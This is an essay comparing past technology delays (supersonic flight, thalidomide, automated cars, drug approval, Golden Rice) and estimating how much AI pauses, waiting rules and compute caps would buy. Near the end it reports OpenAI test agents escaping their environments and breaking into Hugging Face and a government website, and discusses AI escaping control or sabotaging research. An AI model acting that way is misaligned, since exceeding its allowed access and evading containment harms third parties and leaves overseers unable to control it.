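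Meanwhile, engineers looked for ways to make the boom quieter. In 2003 NASA and its partners reshaped the nose of an F-5E fighter and showed that this changed the boom on the ground. NASA then commissioned the X-59, a long, thin aircraft designed to make a soft thump. It first flew in October 2025 and reached its intended speed, 1.4 times the speed of sound, in June 2026. After 25 flights nobody had measured the thump, because a chase plane had accompanied every flight and its booms drowned out the X-59 (NASA, 2026). NASA took ownership of the aircraft on 18 November 2026, according to GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026). The agency still has to test the sound and then ask residents of several communities what they think of it.

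The government did not wait for the answer. In June 2025, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (Trump, 2025) directed the FAA to repeal the ban and set an interim noise standard. A year later the agency proposed allowing supersonic flight over land if the pressure of any boom at the surface stays at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Operators would have to show the FAA that they could meet the limit, but would no longer need permission for each flight.

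The proposal relies on a technique called *Mach cutoff*. Sound travels faster in warm air, and the air near the ground is usually warmer than the air at cruising height, so shock waves bend upwards as they descend. If an aircraft flies high enough and only slightly faster than sound, the waves turn back before they reach the ground. Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025. The X-59's thump would not qualify if it exceeded the limit, because the FAA thinks quiet aircraft shapes need more study.

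The ban has not ended yet. According to Aero Corner's *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric*, the public comment period closed on 17 August 2026, and the FAA has not issued a final rule. Critics want a limit based on how loud a boom sounds. If the FAA later agrees with the critics, manufacturers could face a second change of rules. The FAA aims to finish this rule by mid-2027, along with another on take-off, landing and cruising noise. AviationPros reports that bills to repeal the ban have passed the House of Representatives and a Senate committee.

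The ban's effect is disputed. Dourado and Hammond (2016), in *Make America Boom Again*, blame it for the lack of a supersonic industry. In the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Congress should legalize supersonic flight*, Dourado adds that airliners now cruise more slowly than the Boeing 707 did in 1958. These accounts probably blame the ban too much. Supersonic flight over the oceans remained legal, yet no company built a successor to Concorde for those routes. Concorde burned a great deal of fuel per passenger, and oil prices rose steeply a few months after the ban. Still, manufacturers had much less reason to try when they could not sell supersonic aircraft for flights between New York and Los Angeles.

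Dourado is more persuasive when he argues that NASA, which had studied sonic booms for decades, already knew enough to set a standard. The FAA's proposal partly supports him, because it takes the limit of 0.11 from two studies, one of Concorde's booms published in 1980 and one based on flights that NASA made in 2012. Better weather data and avionics have since made Mach cutoff more practical, but the FAA could have replaced the speed limit with a strict noise limit years ago, which would have given companies a target.

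### Comparing the four delays

| | Recombinant DNA | Thalidomide in the US | Mitochondrial donation in Britain | Supersonic flight over the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held back** | Two types of experiment, for seven months | Sale of the drug, for almost 38 years | Use in patients, until 2015 | Civil flights faster than sound, since 1973 |
| **In the meantime** | Scientists agreed on precautions | Other countries discovered the birth defects, and a new use | Experts reviewed safety and ethics | Engineers worked on quieter flight |
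| **Terms of arrival** | Containment matched to risk, soon relaxed | One approved use, with tight control of supply | One licensed clinic, with approval for each patient | A proposed limit on noise |
| **Probably otherwise** | The same experiments with fewer precautions, and little harm | Perhaps thousands more injured babies | A continued ban | Some loud flights, and perhaps earlier quiet ones |

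All four delays were fairly easy to enforce. Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974, and most of them depended on public money and on journals that could refuse their papers. The one company that wanted to sell thalidomide in the United States needed one agency's permission. Fertility clinics need licences, and a supersonic airliner flying over a city is easy to detect. Where enforcement was weaker, as with the thalidomide samples or the embryo transfer in Mexico, people got around the delay.

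In each case somebody also had the authority to allow the technology. NIH could relax its guidelines, and the FDA could approve thalidomide for leprosy while keeping it away from everyone else. Ministers could make an exception for mitochondrial disease without reopening the whole law on embryos, because Parliament had given them that power. The FAA had similar authority over supersonic flight but for decades had little reason to use it, because residents would have blamed the agency for sonic booms and hardly anybody blamed it for the lack of supersonic aircraft.

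The supersonic ban lasted so long partly because nobody had to decide when it should end. The FAA could keep putting off its decision by asking for more research, since there was always more to do. In contrast, the Asilomar meeting forced a decision about recombinant DNA within months, and Richardson-Merrell kept pressing Kelsey for an answer. A forced decision can still be a poor one, as the pause on gain-of-function research showed.

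We cannot use these four cases to work out how often delay improves the terms, because they are well known and were not picked at random. Historians and regulators remember Asilomar and Kelsey because they make good stories, while a delay that achieved nothing may leave little trace. Four cases would also be too few even if they were a random sample. If we count the first three as delays that improved the terms and the supersonic ban as one that mostly did not, three successes out of four would be statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent.

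These cases are more useful as evidence of how a delay can work, especially where another country made a different choice at about the same time. The contrast between American and German births is strong evidence because the drug was the same and the difference was so large. The one between Newcastle and Mexico is weaker because it involves few children and no known difference in their health. Recombinant DNA has no good comparison because scientists everywhere observed the moratorium.

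## When has waiting cost more than it saved?

Some delays keep people from a technology that would have saved their lives. Researchers have tried to estimate the losses from delaying automated cars, new medicines and Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Each estimate depends on a guess about what would have happened without the delay, and some of these guesses are much better than others.

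### Automated cars

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, compares selling automated cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Their model needs assumptions about how fast drivers switch, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive and whether ordinary cars get safer too. It doesn't predict any of these, as *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) explains, so Kalra and Groves tried 500 different futures.

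Over 15 years, early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures. Over 30 years, waiting never came out ahead. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By release |
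| Automated cars drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths here. A much simpler calculation shows why. If human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths every year, and both the use and the safety of automated cars rise steadily between the dates in the table, early release saves 840,000 lives and waiting saves 430,000. That is almost the same ratio as RAND's. Only 7 percent of the 840,000 are saved in the first 15 years, when the cars are still few and imperfect. Early release saves more lives mainly because drivers take decades to switch, so an earlier start puts more people in safe cars later.

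The other important assumption is that cars improve through use, because driving more miles on more kinds of road gives the software more to learn from. If testing alone could make the cars 90 percent safer by 2035, and companies began selling them then, waiting would do better than it does under this assumption. But in the simple calculation it would still save almost a third fewer lives than early release if drivers took 30 years to switch, and would match early release only if they switched within about 12 years. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that cars would improve quickly without wide use.

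The same reasoning can justify releasing cars that are worse than human drivers. If the cars started out 10 percent more dangerous but still became 90 percent safer by 2035, the simple calculation gives about 30 extra deaths in the first 18 months and almost the same number of lives saved by 2070. Koopman and Widen (2024) object in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that trade-offs like this move risk from future road users to present ones. They also doubt that anyone could measure a small improvement in time. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 74 million miles, so confirming a 10 percent reduction in deaths would take more than 20 billion miles of driving. A regulator could not know that a new car was 10 percent safer before allowing it on the road.

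A bad crash could also turn the public against the technology. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian another car had knocked into its path. Both companies' driverless programmes shut down. Kalra accepted that a backlash could lead to more deaths than anything else, and thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. On RAND's figures, early release still saves more lives on average if the chance that it permanently ends the industry is below 47 percent, assuming waiting carries no such risk.

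(Kalra's husband was running a robotics company that developed automated vehicles when the study came out. RAND states that he had no influence on it.)

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded city by city. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That rate is 82 percent lower, which amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes over the distance driven. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95 percent less frequent.

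The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out freeways, its human figure includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo adds an estimate for injury crashes that people never report to the police. But a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found fewer crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of individual crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than human drivers'. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which partly explains why so few people were hurt. Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm conclusion, since human drivers would have had only about four in 271 million miles.

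This record supports RAND's optimism about the cars but weakens its case against waiting. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Waymo passed the 75 percent threshold, at least for injuries on city streets, after less than a ten-thousandth of that distance. Earlier studies, done when the fleet was much smaller, had already found crash rates 55 to 64 percent below those of human drivers. Although the methods differ, the cars seem to have become quite safe without the wide use that Kalra and Groves thought necessary, but they still needed some use on public roads.

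Freeways have been harder for Waymo. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides nationwide after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November three cars entered another closure near San Francisco, and soon afterwards one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company again stopped freeway rides everywhere, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

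Two more recalls followed, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was issued because vehicles entered closed freeway lanes, and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 closed-lane incidents since the start of October, with no collisions or injuries, and notes that one of the two faults still had no fix.

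Waymo's safety figures exclude freeways, so they are not evidence that the pause in freeway rides is causing deaths. The pause also has little downside, because Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest, and it can keep testing on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

### Medicines

Approvals of new drugs in the United States slowed after a 1962 law required companies to prove their drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic estimate of the cost in 1973. Using data from before the law, he predicted that roughly 40 new drugs a year would have appeared without it, compared with the actual number of about 16. He then used what people had paid for earlier drugs to estimate what the missing ones would have been worth to patients, and subtracted the money patients no longer wasted on drugs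 that didn't work. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases. His main estimate was in money, although people often cite it as evidence of deaths.

Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had no such law. Peltzman also assumed that doctors would soon stop prescribing drugs that did not work, but when the FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products that were on the market in 1962, it judged about 30 percent of them ineffective.

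In a 1985 *Cato Journal* article, Dale Gieringer compared the United States with countries that approved drugs sooner. He estimated that the FDA's extra caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade, while its delays led to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths. The second range is wide because it depends heavily on which drugs one counts and how many lives each would have saved. Another critic of the FDA, William Wardell, had estimated that the heart drug practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. Britain approved practolol in 1970 but withdrew it from general use about five years later because it had damaged patients' eyes and abdomens. Similar drugs without these effects did turn out to save lives after heart attacks.

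Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Drugs reached patients sooner, but companies still had to run the same kinds of trials. In a 2005 working paper, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the years of life lost at 56,000 at most, even if the law was blamed for all the harm from drugs approved under it and later withdrawn. The law mostly cut the time applications spent waiting for a reviewer, when nobody was learning anything about the drug.

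Hurrying reviewers can lead them to approve less safe drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its new deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

The time spent testing a drug should also depend on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what chance of approving a useless drug regulators should accept to minimize overall harm to patients. The conventional limit is 2.5 percent. They would accept about 25 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only a little over 1 percent for prostate cancer.

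Drug regulators have a reason to wait too long, because people notice the victims of early approval more easily than the victims of delay. Patients injured by a drug can name it, sue its maker and testify to Congress, while patients who die before a drug arrives may never have heard of it, and nobody can tell which of them it would have saved. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could not find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug.

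People harmed by a delay sometimes know it. In 1988, people with AIDS who knew that experimental drugs existed protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand them. Some harms from approved drugs are hard to see. Doctors noticed thalidomide because the birth defects it caused were so unusual, but the painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common, and it stayed on sale for more than five years.

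### Golden Rice

Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and make infections more deadly. Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists announced the first version in 2000, but India has not adopted it. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay, through early deaths, blindness and other ill health.

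The estimate comes from an option-value model like those described earlier. Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that India must have perceived the costs of approving the crop as at least $199 million a year to keep waiting. They treat this figure as a measure of the opposition's power. But the model assumes that the government had a finished crop to approve, and attributes the whole delay to the government's decision.

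The weakest part of the argument about Golden Rice is the assumption that opponents caused its delay. The first version had too little beta-carotene to help much, and a far richer one appeared only in 2005. Breeders then spent years on a strain that yielded poorly. When Indian scientists bred it into a popular local variety, the plants were stunted and pale because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have argued that such problems explain the delay better than activism does. Strict rules on field trials may also have slowed the breeding, so opponents could still be responsible for part of the delay.

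The health benefit is also uncertain. Older trials suggested that vitamin A supplements cut deaths among young children by almost a quarter. A trial in northern India with about a million children, published in 2013, found a reduction of only 4 percent, which could have been due to chance. Critics of that trial doubt that all the children received their capsules. If the smaller effect is right, Golden Rice would have saved far fewer lives. But Wesseler and Zilberman's figure is only about 6 percent of the burden that earlier researchers had attributed to vitamin A deficiency in India, so they did not assume that the rice would solve the whole problem.

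Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had accepted Golden Rice as safe to eat by 2018. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially. After Greenpeace and local farmers' groups sued, the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024 on the grounds that scientists had not reached a consensus on the rice's safety. By then, Bangladesh had been considering an application for more than six years. The evidence that Golden Rice is dangerous is very weak, so the delays since the crop has been ready are much harder to defend than the wait before it was ready.

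### What makes delay costly?

Delay does more harm than it prevents in these cases partly because the harm from going ahead is limited. If a car or a drug kills people, the company can recall the car or a regulator can withdraw the drug, which prevents further deaths. An engineered virus, by contrast, would keep spreading even after its makers regretted releasing it.

Suppose delaying a technology for a year leads to 10,000 deaths. If going ahead too early could kill at most 50,000 people before somebody stopped it, the delay breaks even only if it lowers the chance of that outcome by 20 percentage points. If the worst case is the death of all 8.3 billion people, lowering the chance by one in 830,000 is enough. The benefits of going ahead can also be larger. For a superintelligence that ended all deaths, the break-even reduction in risk was 0.75 percentage points for each year of delay.

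Cars, drugs and crops begin to bring benefits soon after release, so each year of waiting loses a year of those benefits. The same can be true of a technology that might cause a global catastrophe. But such a catastrophe would also destroy the benefits of every other technology, whereas a bad drug leaves other drugs in place.

Finally, people can learn from failures that are small enough to survive. Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents revealed a fault without hurting anybody. Small failures are less useful if the catastrophe would happen in a different way, for example because an AI model behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control. Even automated cars have this problem to some extent. Koopman and Widen point out that one bad software update could make hundreds of cars fail at once, a kind of failure that a long record of separate crashes would not predict.

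Some technologies, such as gene drives, could go in either class. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a whole wild population. Researchers hope to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly young African children, so delay could mean many more deaths. But mosquitoes cross borders, and nobody could recall them. The case for going ahead resembles the case for a new drug if the worst outcome is the loss of one mosquito species in one region, even though the release is permanent. That case is much weaker if the drive could seriously damage other species. Researchers could find out more by first releasing a version designed to die out after a few generations.

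Advanced AI is hard to classify because the same model can pose both kinds of risk. Its mistakes on medical questions are limited, and its developer can correct them, but it might help someone make a virus. A government could restrict the dangerous uses and allow the rest, as California did when it closed the freeways to Waymo and left the streets open. That would not be enough if the main danger came from developing the model or from the company using it to build a more capable one.

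## How much time would slowing AI buy, and when would it count most?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the steps AI companies have taken so far to slow down would delay dangerous AI by days or weeks, that the laws now under discussion might delay it by months or a year, and that a treaty between the United States and China might delay it by a decade or more. The value of a delay also depends on when it happens, because one year in which researchers can learn from the systems themselves may do more good than several earlier years in which they can only guess what those systems will be like.

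### A short pause with the finished system

Bostrom's formula for the best time to deploy superintelligence assumed that safety improves at a steady rate, but his more detailed model allows the rate to change. Until superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, so safety improves at a moderate rate. Once they have the real system, they can run it in a confined setting, probe it for failures and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" of very fast progress lasting weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress. Progress then returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow.

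Suppose superintelligence would carry a 30 percent risk if released the day it was ready, and that a year of research beforehand cuts the risk by a twentieth, while the first year with the real system halves it. Taking an extra year to build the system and pausing for a year after building it would delay the benefits equally, but the first would lower the risk to 28.5 percent and the second to 15 percent. Developers could even build the system a year sooner, pause for a year, and release it on the original date with a risk of about 16 percent instead of 30.

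Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years, and in some of them people should also speed up development to reach the pause sooner. He still counts only people alive today, as he did in his simplest model, where any risk below 97 percent was acceptable.

He also lets the length of the pause depend on safety tests. Nobody knows at first how risky the finished system is, and researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk at that point. If the first test follows the first such cut, a system that starts with an 80 percent risk has only a 10 percent chance of passing three tests in a row, so the tests can expose a very dangerous system. They can't show that a system is safe, because one that starts with a 20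 percent risk passes all three about two thirds of the time and still carries a 10 percent risk afterwards.

The plan's weak point is that the finished system has to stay harmless until its release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) lists several more break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one at an Australian government website, and reports that the company has warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. These agents did little lasting damage, but a superintelligence that escaped during Bostrom's pause might do a great deal. If developers can't confine the finished system, they should pause earlier, with the strongest system they can still control.

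### Is it ever too early to slow down?

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to have been useful, and compares pausing then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

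This is a good argument about alignment research, but people can also use a delay to negotiate treaties and work out how to verify them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took more than eleven years, and scientists spent decades designing a network to verify a nuclear test ban. Governments could have begun similar work for AI in 2023, however little researchers could learn from the models of the time. But they could also have done it without slowing AI, so the length of treaty negotiations is a better reason to prepare early than to pause early.

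Some in the AI industry have asked for this kind of preparation. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable way to slow or stop AI development, in effect one that companies would agree on before they needed it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The AI employees' open letter of July said that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

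An early pause might also leave people with no extra time when they need it most. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can predict exactly when the critical period will come, and that pausing and restarting before it may not lengthen it, and may even shorten it. Unused chips that built up during the pause could shorten it, as described earlier. The essay recommends adjustable limits instead, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to halt AI and then resume from a worse position.

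The AI Futures Project is confident that governments should slow AI sharply once it can fully automate software engineering, which the group defines as the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, according to the group's *How to pace the US frontier*. Some members think slowing AI sharply now would clearly help, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. All of them want governments and companies to try moderate limits immediately, because officials would learn how to run them and find it easier to tighten an existing rule than to introduce one in a crisis.

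Waiting for a milestone also requires somebody to notice when it is reached. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

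### Six weeks, two weeks and ninety days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants companies to slow down. Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days at first and let a regulator extend the wait.

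Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much each measure would delay dangerous AI:

| Measure | Status | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | Anthropic is doing this | 2 to 3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Anthropic will try this | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
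| Wait 60 to 90 days | Amodei wants this in law | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. The 14-day estimate assumes the rule stays in place throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. The estimate for the longer wait assumes the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

A six-week delay to pretraining delays dangerous AI by only a few days because other research continues. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing algorithms, preparing data and improving their existing models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. If dangerous AI needs both a training run due to finish in summer 2027 and a research breakthrough that will take until the end of that year, starting the run six weeks late doesn't change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland thinks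 the project's model slightly underestimates the delay, but the model would have to be badly wrong for the true delay to be close to six weeks.

A waiting period adds more delay because it slows the research itself, and does so again with every new model. Suppose each model makes research twice as fast as the one before, and researchers using a model ready today could produce the next one in three months. The table shows what happens if researchers must wait two months before using each new model and keep working with older ones in the meantime.

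| | No wait | Two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next model | Month 3 | Month 4 | 1 month |
| The one after | Month 4.5 | Month 6.5 | 2 months |
| The one after that | Month 5.25 | Month 8 | 2.75 months |

The first wait delays research by only one month because the older model still works at half the speed. The delays then add up from one model to the next. If each model sped up research by only a few percent, researchers would lose very little time by using the previous one. The rule therefore slows AI most when AI is accelerating fastest. As the AI Futures Project points out, people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose such a rule, since they should expect it to have little effect.

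Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This can be true even if the AI Futures Project is right, because Anthropic may release its next model six weeks late and lose customers to rivals while its research hardly slows. The project's estimate also doesn't account for what the time was for. If Anthropic would otherwise have trained a powerful model before it could protect the weights from theft, six weeks of security work might be worth much more than a three-day delay suggests.

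### How fast is AI speeding up AI?

From August to October 2026, a team from METR spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

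Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

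In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks AI itself accounts for less than half of that acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but Tadepalli points to the computing power researchers use for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If those chips explain much of the acceleration, limiting the supply of them would be an effective way to slow AI progress.

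If Anthropic halved its current pace, it would only return to the pace METR measured up to October 2025, which few people at the time thought was slow. Amodei accepts that progress "will still seem fast" under his proposals.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. People who doubt a runaway acceleration can point to experiments that take a fixed time to run, which is also Trammell's argument about research that has to happen in sequence. Others think growth in computing power determines how fast AI improves. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, so a length that had been doubling every six months would take a year to double. But the model assumes that better software alone can't produce a runaway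 acceleration, so it can't be used to argue that one won't happen.

If the doubters are right, a delay is less urgent, because people will have more time with each generation of models anyway. A delay would also give up more benefits for the same reduction in danger. The doubters should still want to find out early whether they are right, and METR could find this out better if it were free to publish its evidence.

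### Limits on computing power

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for this purpose and 19 percent to serve customers. Most of that 64 percent would move to serving customers and to other work, such as safety research. They roughly estimate that capping the share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

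A formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli uses, helps explain why such a deep cut buys only about a year:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Cutting the research share from 64 to 15 percent leaves research with 23 percent of its original computing power. If the cut affects only experiments, research continues at about 52 percent of its earlier speed, because researchers can choose their experiments more carefully. Work that would have taken a year then takes almost two. If the company also has to cut the number of AI researchers it runs by the same proportion, the speed falls to 23 percent, and the same work takes more than four years. These figures ignore the new chips the company would keep buying, which would shorten the delay.

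Larsen and Dean think an extra year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to agree on a longer delay. Part of the problem is that a constant cap gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, according to the AI Futures Project. The group would rather have that time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and the models are better at helping with safety research.

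A rule against using recent models for AI research does the opposite, slowing the later stages more than the earlier ones. The project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months ago. This would gain time and also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage the research and shape its own successor. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find the compute cap about as good as this waiting rule, or slightly better. They think the best policy would combine them, because the cap would slow AI immediately and the waiting rule would become more important as AI improved.

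Either rule needs inspectors who know what a company's chips are doing, because a company could obey a waiting rule on the chips that inspectors can see and break it on others. Lifland (2026) therefore wants companies to start reporting how they use their computing power, with outside auditors checking the reports (*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Larsen and Dean would have companies log every job, separate research that makes AI more capable from everything else, and publish the totals. They admit that the line is hard to draw, since a lot of safety research also makes models more useful.

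A company could also move computing power from its customers to safety research, without slowing its research on capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) modelled this with the same starting point as the earlier example, in which a 12-month pause cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Moving the computing power, mostly at the beginning, cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent. When the starting risk was 25 percent, it fell to 14 percent. Rules that also slowed research on capabilities, under the same limit on lost services, reduced the risk by at most one more percentage point.

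This result is awkward for people who want to slow AI, but it depends on how much safety research more computing power can buy. If most of the important work has to be done in sequence, extra chips will help much less than Gan's model implies, and extra months will help more. The result also depends on a limit on how much service customers can lose. Slowing research counts against that limit because customers wait longer for better models. Someone who cared less about those services would accept a longer delay.

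### How long can a leader wait?

A country or company that slows down alone can't usually delay AI by more than its lead. Suppose it is six months ahead of a rival that keeps working at a steady speed. If it stops, the rival catches up after six months. If it works at half speed, the rival catches up after a year, during which the leader has done six months' work. In both cases, the leader has delayed AI by six months.

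The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. They learn a lot by copying American models and algorithms, and would then have nothing new to copy. China could catch up much faster by stealing the weights of American models or training its own models on their output. Parrack calls America's lead "functionally illusory" if China can do either. In that case, slowing down to improve security could leave the United States further ahead.

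Parrack's larger argument is that the United States could slow down without falling behind China because it has about nine times as much AI computing power. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. If so, the American laboratory could slow to just over half its full speed and still keep pace with its Chinese rival. It could do this for as long as its advantage in computing power lasted, so the size of the current lead would matter much less.

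This depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips from China, and on China not combining its laboratories' chips in one project. Parrack considers the possibility that either condition fails, and replies that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. That would help with many economic and military tasks, but it would help less if the danger came from one very capable, carelessly built system.

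Slowing down may also delay progress less than it seems, because haste causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a release it cancelled over safety concerns. Parrack suggests that OpenAI might have progressed just as quickly at a steadier pace.

A single company has less room to delay than a country, because its closest rivals are usually in the same country and only a few months behind. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter explains why Anthropic might refuse to stop alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if it gets there first and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. A delay that raises the first figure to 85 percent is then worthwhile only if it carries less than a 20 percent chance of losing the lead.

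Anthropic could use this reasoning to justify short delays while rejecting long ones, which is roughly what it has done. But every company can believe it is the most responsible one. If they all do, each will refuse to slow down much for fear of the others, even if they would all prefer a slower race. A law that applies to every company in the country removes this problem domestically, but removing it abroad takes an agreement between countries.

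### Ten years or more

If China slows down too, the American lead no longer limits the delay. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing AI within the United States can gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, slowing down gains ten years.

In the scenario, governments hold back new algorithms, and researchers have to publish their work so that everyone can see what the others are doing. Companies meanwhile keep building data centres, which leaves a great deal of unused computing power that the project calls "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, either country could use it for a sudden sprint. An arrangement the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction" is meant to prevent this.

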